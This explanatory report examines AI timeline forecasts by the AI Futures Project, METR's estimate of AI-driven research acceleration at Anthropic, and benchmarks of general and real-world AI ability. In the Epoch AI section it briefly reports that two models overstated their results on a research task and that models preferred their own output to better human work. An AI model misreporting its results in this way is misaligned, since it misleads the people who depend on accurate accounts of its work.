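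In the time-horizon method, an author chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculates the effective compute at which AI would reach it. The present horizon is easier to measure than uplift. But the authors say the method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon to require or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards, and their assumptions lead to vastly different dates.

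For the revenue method, an author guesses what annual revenue a company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder. The method then estimates when the leading AI developer will reach that revenue. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points so far, so at the present pace of 15 points a year it would rise tenfold every year. If the guess is 100 times today's revenue, tenfold growth would reach it in two years. The authors expected growth to slow and assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, it would take 2.6 years.

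Revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability than a time horizon. A company can increase its revenue by raising its profit margin or by using more of its computers to serve customers, even if its AI gets no better at coding.

Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The authors prefer it because they think its target is less uncertain and its growth closer to a steady exponential. In the full model, an author enters today's uplift and its growth rate. The model uses these to calculate how the difficulty of coding tasks varies, and from that the ability level at which AI could do all of them. In the median case, uplift at that level is 32.

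### Working the uplift model by hand

The August update also includes a simple version with only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model follows uplift minus 1. If this quantity doubles every D months, the Automated Coder arrives after

D × log₂((target − 1) / (uplift today − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give log₂(19) × 5, or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. The rows below show how the result changes with different inputs.

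| Uplift today | Target | Doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 7 months | 30 months | February 2029 |
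| 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 32 | 7 months | 51 months | November 2030 |

Raising the target from 20 to 32 delays the date by only about four months, which supports the paper's claim that the exact target matters less here. Today's uplift matters much more, especially when it is small. A small increase from 1.04 to 1.2 makes uplift minus 1 five times as large and brings the date forward by almost a year.

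Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Kokotajlo settled on 2 and regarded 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible value.

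The doubling time rests on weaker evidence. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. The Mythos preview was well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend in ability, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

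The authors acknowledge that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but argue that this bias distorts the growth rate only if it is getting worse. Some of the apparent growth could also come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently. The 1.25 was a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey.

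A reader of the update questioned the method. Uplift measures how much faster AI makes people work, but an Automated Coder has to work without human help. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and engineers do the other 5% at their old speed. The uplift is 1/0.05, or 20, which is Kokotajlo's target. But if the AI can't do that last 5% at all, a company without engineers could never finish a program.

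The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and uses the growth of uplift to estimate when. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes the targets of 20 and 32 depend on a guess about how difficult the last few tasks are. Forecasters can't learn much about those tasks from data collected while AI still needs a lot of human help.

### The authors' own adjustments

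All three authors adjusted the model's results for things they thought it left out before publishing their forecasts. Their forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. They had not made this clear before August, and some of them had been assuming it while the supplementary material implied the opposite.

Kokotajlo made the smallest changes. He was slightly more confident than the model because the three methods agreed, and he moved his date for the Automated Coder one month earlier based on a comparison of real events with his scenario *AI 2027*. He estimated that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. A speed of 60% would put it in early 2028.

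Lifland set his forecast later than the new model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. The model behind *AI 2027* had put a similar but somewhat harder milestone in December 2028, and he had published 2030 instead. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He made a smaller correction this time because the authors had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also suspected that a shortage of good training data would slow progress more than the model allowed.

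The August update gives him some support, since it corrects two errors of this kind. The program had attributed the current rate of progress to humans alone, although AI was already speeding up research, so it forecast the Automated Coder too early. It had also left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI after finding a better algorithm, so its forecast of progress after the Automated Coder was too fast.

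Halstead thought the model was too confident. He lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, and the chance of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The second change nearly doubles the chance that the Automated Coder comes after January 2035 or never, from just over 10% to 20%.

Halstead also adjusted the time between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, the expert-level AI. The model doesn't let AI speed up the design and production of chips, so he limited how long this period could last. Each simulation had an equal chance of using a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. He thought the model might also be missing some unavoidable delays, so he set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations.

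These corrections are sensible, but the round numbers show that they are rough guesses. The published probabilities look like the output of a detailed calculation. Readers can rerun that calculation on the project's website, but they can't check Halstead's decision to take off ten percentage points in the same way.

### Is the agreement between the three methods independent evidence?

Kokotajlo wrote that he was struck by how the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods had independently given almost the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give. If the methods really were independent, their agreement would be a good reason for more confidence.

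As with the survey answers, averaging helps much less when the errors are shared. Suppose each of three methods is typically wrong by 12 months. Their average is typically wrong by about 7 months if the errors are unrelated, but by about 11 months if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, meaning that the methods tend to be wrong in the same direction. Such methods would usually agree with one another even when all of them were wrong.

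The three methods are likely to have similar errors because they all run inside the same model, with the same feedback loop and projections of computing power, which the authors had last updated in December 2025. The same people also guessed the inputs for every method. The AI Futures Project admits that its authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. Lifland did see the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

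Those inputs left plenty of room for bias. In the time-horizon method, raising the target from one working month to three working years delays the predicted date by 21 months, even with a constant doubling time of four months. The dates in the uplift table span three and a half years. An author who already expected an Automated Coder in 2028 could unintentionally choose reasonable inputs that gave that year under either method.

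Still, the methods use different data. METR's horizons come from test tasks, uplift mostly from surveys and expert estimates, and revenue from what customers pay. If companies had accidentally trained their models on tasks very similar to METR's, the measured horizons would be too long, but customers wouldn't have paid more. So the methods' agreement gives some protection against a fault in one dataset. In a better test, different people would choose the inputs for each method without seeing one another's results.

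All three methods share a feedback loop, so a fault in it could affect all their forecasts even when they agree. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that the model had underestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI progress. METR's study of Anthropic implied that AI progress was running at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

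## How the AI Futures forecasts changed between 2025 and November 2026

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It postponed its forecast dates that December, then brought them forward in April 2026, again slightly in August, and by much more on November 10. Forecasters can change a date because of new evidence, a rebuilt model or a change of mind, but these don't give outsiders equally good reasons to revise their own forecasts.

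The team forecasts several milestones, each harder than the last. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which replaces a company's scientists, comes between the Automated Coder (AC) and TED-AI. By Lifland and colleagues' definition, SAR is reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The table compares each author's median only with that author's earlier median for the same milestone.

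| Author | Milestone | Revision | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AC | April 2026 | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | AC | April 2026 | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | April 2026 | 2030 | About 18 months earlier |
| Kokotajlo | SAR | November 2026 | End of 2028 | 2027 |
| Lifland | SAR | November 2026 | About 2030 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's November date for SAR is earlier than his April date for AC, even though SAR is harder to reach. The gap between the two dates therefore understates how far his forecast moved.

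### The year in the title

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent within one year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the year he thought most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change".

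Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a somewhat harder version of the AC, was later, at 2030. The year in the scenario's title was therefore earlier than either man's median when it came out, but many readers understandably took that year as the team's forecast.

### December 2025 and the reported delay

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind the scenario. *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from the team's new assumption that AI would speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding.

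This was mainly a change to the model, and it rested on an assumption that was a matter of judgment, because outsiders had very little data on how much AI was speeding up work inside the leading companies. There was also some evidence of slower progress, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

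Newspapers reported the new dates as a delay from 2027. The forecasters replied on January 27 that the reports had compared a mode, 2027, with medians. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028. His new median for TED-AI was 2030. The two milestones differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a change of about two years rather than the three implied by the scenario's title. The newspapers were still right that the team now expected a longer wait.

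It was also easy to mistake the change in the model's forecast for an equal change in the team's own views. The model's forecast had moved by three to five years, but Lifland had already published a later date than the old model's. His new median for the AC was early 2032, about two years after his 2030 date for the slightly harder superhuman coder. A report that the team had "delayed AGI by five years" would therefore have overstated how far his own forecast had moved.

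### The two revisions before November

The April 2026 revision was based on more new evidence. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks, which showed faster growth in time horizons, and the results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that began in 2024. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Sales also suggested fast progress, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

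Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This change of judgment accounted for about six months of the shift in his AC date, or very roughly a third, so an author's impression of a single AI system can account for much of a revision.

In April, the AI Futures team also cited predictions from some researchers at AI companies, who still expected AI to automate AI research even sooner than the team did. The team gave these predictions a little weight, because many other researchers expected it to take longer.

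In August the team made large changes to the model, adding the uplift and revenue methods, but the forecast dates hardly moved. The new evidence in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* included preliminary results from a P-Zero Research test of research taste, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose answers the testers could check. Lifland responded by raising his estimated rate of improvement in AI's research taste by about a tenth. Kokotajlo's estimate was already higher, and he didn't change it.

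The authors also agreed in August to leave deliberate slowdowns out of their forecasts. This decision alone would move the forecast date earlier for any author who had previously allowed for regulation or a voluntary slowdown.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

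The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

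Much of this progress was invisible from outside. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that the company had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

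The result depends heavily on how the analyst does the calculation. Reasonable alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make their later growth look too fast, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

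METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Anthropic's staff said that AI mostly helped them with research and rarely contributed entirely on its own. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff had given them little thought and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

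The 80% figure is much less well supported than the 1.9 figure. METR had no comparison company doing the same research without AI, so it had to use judgment to combine interviews, surveys and internal data. Its team disagreed about the evidence, and METR attributes the "about twice" conclusion only to most of the staff on the project.

Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community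 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said too much was missing, and some doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that the team read the data wishfully, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

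### How 2030 became 2027

Lifland and his colleagues based their figure of 1.7 for AI's effect on the pace of progress on METR's two estimates. Crediting AI with 80% of the measured increase gives about the same answer:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

By the same arithmetic, the figure of 1.4 for all developers would give only 1.3.

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Suppose half of progress comes from adding computing power, which AI does not yet speed up. The other half, from better algorithms, would then have to run 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to finish, so their own work would have to speed up even more.

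The authors then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
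| Run the full model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

They also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, who had estimated in a 2021 report that AGI had about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. Under the model, superintelligence is about a year away if AI can keep improving itself through software alone, which would mean SAR sometime in 2027.

The first method explains much of Lifland's move from about 2030 to 2027. It assumes that progress continues at its recent rate without speeding up. Because that rate is far above the historical one, AI's research taste would still reach the level needed for SAR in the second half of 2027. Lifland could therefore move his date substantially without accepting METR's 80%. If AI did cause most of the acceleration, better AI should speed up research further, which is a reason to expect SAR even earlier.

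The full model takes that feedback into account. This time the analysis kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In a typical remaining future, AI's research taste had matched a median human researcher's by September, and the median date for SAR was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the dates later, because the growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of the futures that met the first requirement.

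This filtering treats the 1.7 as a known fact, although METR's estimate was very uncertain. The August model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. Suppose that 4% was a reasonable starting point, and that a study like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it was real would be

0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

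The August model therefore gave reason to doubt METR's estimate, but the forecasters decided that the model was probably wrong instead. Anthropic's published estimate and its staff's reports gave this decision some support, since they pointed in the same direction as METR's estimate. The forecasters could not confidently identify which part of the model had failed. One possibility is the assumption they changed in December 2025, when they lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

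The November forecast rests on new evidence, some quick new calculations and a judgment about whether to believe the evidence or the model when they conflicted. AI Futures published it five days after METR's report because they thought it was urgent. They warned that it might contain modeling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### What the authors predicted for TED-AI

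The AI Futures forecasters all now thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Their probabilities for TED-AI arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. This range should not be reported as a median of 2027, because only a forecaster above 50% has a median before 2028.

The change is still very large. In the forecast that Toby Ord examined in early 2026, Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 28% chance by January 2029. In November, even the lowest figure for January 2028 was higher than that, though part of this change had already happened in April. The chance is lower for TED-AI than for SAR because there is less time for it. If SAR arrives in September 2027, it has four months to help produce an AI that beats top experts in law, medicine and every other kind of cognitive work.

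The November post was more careful than its title, which described the intelligence explosion as looking likely to happen "in 2027 After All". In January the forecasters had complained that newspapers misread 2027 as their original forecast, and "after all" encourages that misreading.

### The condition on the forecast

The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although one was a serious possibility at the time. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic later postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). A six-week delay by one company is probably not a substantial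 slowdown, but the forecasters themselves were urging an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Assuming no slowdown can raise the probability of SAR in 2027 from below 50% to above it. A forecaster who gives SAR a 60% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, has an overall figure of 45%. A headline that this forecaster expects SAR in 2027 would be wrong, even though 60% is the correct conditional figure. The conditional forecast will also be hard to score. If governments impose a pause in the spring and SAR does not arrive, nobody will learn whether it would have arrived without the pause.

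### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The need for people is compatible with METR's findings, since Anthropic's staff also described AI mainly as an assistant. The steady index is harder to reconcile with a doubling at Anthropic. The companies may differ, their indexes may measure different things, or METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers may be closer to the truth.

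DeepMind's position then became less clear. In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said that using AI to help build later AI systems was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

An October test by Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), is more directly relevant to SAR, which would have to match the best human researchers at coming up with new ideas. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task and the human method was not new to them.

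These results are far from what SAR requires, and they conflict with the impression from P-Zero Research that AI already has an expert's research taste. This may be because choosing between experiments with checkable outcomes is easier than inventing a method. The test covered a single problem, and Epoch AI did not have Anthropic's unreleased models, so it can't rule out rapid progress in 2027. But it gives a reason to doubt that growth on an index of well-specified tasks will carry over to original research. METR lists the index's focus on checkable tasks as one reason its own estimate may be too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data to make a related objection. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario had projected.

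Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should shift to earlier dates but thought that people should have shifted them months before. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that AI was speeding up their research, and six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with its Opus 5.5 model. He argued that a forecaster who could predict that an outside study would confirm these claims should not have waited for it.

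This criticism has some merit, since the forecasters wrote in the April update that they did not put much weight on predictions from company researchers. They had an excuse, because companies benefit from appearing close to a breakthrough. Some of the best evidence was also private. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but METR had access to internal data that forecasters writing in August did not. Still, the forecasters could have given a speed-up of 1.7 more than a 4% chance without believing everything the companies said.

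Mowshowitz thought the updates came late, but he also worried that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised if, by the end of 2028, nobody had slowed AI down and nothing close to SAR existed. It is unclear whether his 2027 figure allows for a slowdown. If it does, he and the AI Futures forecasters may disagree less about the technology than the gap between their numbers implies. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, also gave lower odds than Kokotajlo when the two debated the question.

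## What benchmark scores say about real work

The AI Futures forecasts rely mostly on evidence about coding and AI research, which are a small part of cognitive work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the whole range on one scale, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but these scores, like the reading on a countdown page, are not the probability of AGI or the fraction of the time to AGI that has passed.

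### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues judge whether an AI matches a well-educated adult by scoring it on ten equally weighted abilities. They took the list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and finding which results rise and fall together.

| Ability | What the tests involve | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
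| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information between sessions | 0 | 0 |
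| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability consists of smaller skills with their own points. Long-term memory retrieval, for example, has six points for producing ideas and words fluently and four for not inventing facts. GPT-5 got four points for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts.

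The paper describes tasks and gives sample questions, but it doesn't supply a fixed exam. Anyone can test a model with the best material available and decide how many points it deserves. The lack of a fixed exam makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two careful graders can give the same model different totals.

### Why 57% is neither a chance nor a share of the wait

To turn the score into a probability, someone has to forecast how soon the missing abilities will arrive. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, gives such a forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). He estimates a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Someone who accepted the 57% score but expected slower research could reasonably give much lower chances for the same dates.

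The score is also a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. It rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that pace the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, until early 2029. But long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed gained no points in those 29 months. These three abilities account for 23 of the missing points, and extending their flat trends would never produce AGI. On the other hand, one good invention could add most of the ten points for memory storage at once. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but think memory storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.

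Equal totals can also describe very different systems. Here are two invented ones:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 |
| Speed | 10 | 0 |
| The other eight abilities | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |

System A works quickly but retains nothing between sessions. It could answer a customer's question but could not learn how a particular company does its accounts or remember a correction from last week. System B is slow but can learn the job, and a company could leave it to work overnight or run several copies. An employer would find B far more useful in most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system like A would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

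### Objections to a human model of intelligence

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up points lets strengths make up for serious weaknesses. He replaces the ordinary average with a range of averages that punish imbalance more and more, then takes the mean of the results. GPT-5 falls to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%. (He started from 58% for GPT-5, the figure in the paper's first version.)

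His method would still give systems A and B identical scores, because the result depends only on how uneven the ten numbers are, not on which ability is missing. One of his averages, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. He avoids this by replacing zero with a tiny number, which gives GPT-5 16% on that average, but a number a thousand times larger, and still tiny, would have doubled that score. He is right that a missing ability can undermine the others, but his percentages are no easier to interpret than the original ones.

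A more basic objection is that the psychological theory's success with people is weak evidence that the same tests will predict what a machine can do. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can infer something about a child's memory from a good arithmetic score. That inference fails for GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories. The ten abilities are still a sensible checklist of what people can do.

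The graders also had to make choices that the theory doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists the weights, how human tests are adapted to machines, and the rule for combining the results. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologists' full list has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes basing half of a generality score on sensing and moving. With those weights, an AI with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50%.

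*Continual Learning*, by chrhenning, also questions what the memory tests require. It argues that a model with an external notebook could earn many of the storage points without learning from experience, since learning means getting better at new tasks as well as looking up old facts. This objection mostly holds. Some storage tests require more than recall, such as applying a user's corrections unprompted, but a model could pass those by rereading its notes.

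As of August 2026, the official page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% therefore describes a model from August 2025 and is out of date as a measure of AI's current distance from AGI.

### Paid projects instead of mental tests

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure automation more directly. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the website Upwork, had already completed. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans, games and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

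The AI gets the same written brief and files that the freelancer got. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The AI passes if a majority votes yes, and its score is the percentage of projects it passes. There is no partial credit, so an otherwise good animation that is missing its last scene fails.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. This share was smaller because the projects it passed paid less than average. Graders found poor quality in 46% of the AI systems' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

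| Results published | AI | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and the November figures from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. With 240 projects, the margin of sampling error around 41.3% is about six points, so the lead over Opus 5.5 is much too large to be due to chance.

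Yet Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5. Both claims can be true, because most people ask AI for things that either model does well, while the index consists of long, difficult projects. Pass-or-fail grading also exaggerates some improvements. If many of Opus 5.5's submissions were just below a client's standard, a modest improvement would turn a lot of failures into passes.

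The 41.3% is a share of the projects in this set, not of jobs or of all remote work. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management. Those omissions probably make the score too high as a guide to remote work in general, because the AI never has to find out what an unsure client wants. The researchers also left out back-end programming because graders couldn't easily assess it on their website. AI is good at programming, so that omission probably makes the score too low. A score of 100% is a stricter standard than it sounds, because a second freelancer with the same brief would not always match the first one's work.

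### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own work and published the results on November 17, 2026, as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* People graded the models' work by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model fully met that standard on any task.

Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark-based index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any company that hopes to use AI to check the work of other AI systems.

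An average of 82% with no complete successes can occur when nearly every piece of work has something wrong with it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88% of the available marks on business questions but only 50% of its answers were complete. If each answer had five parts, each with an independent 88% chance of being right, 53% of answers would be complete. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview were three points apart on average marks and more than 14 points apart on complete answers, so the choice of scoring rule can make two models look similar or very different.

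Epoch's standard is demanding, and a new employee might not meet it at first. A draft that is 82% right can also save its user hours. The test is therefore good evidence that these models couldn't replace Epoch's staff in November 2026, but weak evidence about how much they could help. Epoch AI's earlier article *How close is AI to taking my job* used a similar standard, which was whether the writer would want to use the result in practice. The writer gave AI a 5% chance of producing a publication-worthy article from supplied data by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by about the end of 2028.

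### When scores rise faster than ability

A model can do well on a test because its training data contained the questions or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. Sarma and colleagues report documented cases across widely used tests, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by nearly five hours when METR left out its public tasks. Contamination may explain the drop, or the model may have been better at those tasks for other reasons.

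Keeping questions secret is the main defense, and Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% in two steps, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. It also added new tests and dropped one that models had mastered. Over the week of these changes, Fable 5.1 lost its five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra and the two ended level, although neither model had changed.

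Tests also stop being useful when models reach the top score. Sarma and colleagues find that models often do so within two years on leading benchmarks, and on ARC-AGI-3 they took only months. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like puzzles whose rules the AI has to work out as it plays. In spring 2026 the best models scored below 1%, and François Chollet, who helped create the test, said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used about half as many moves per level as people did.

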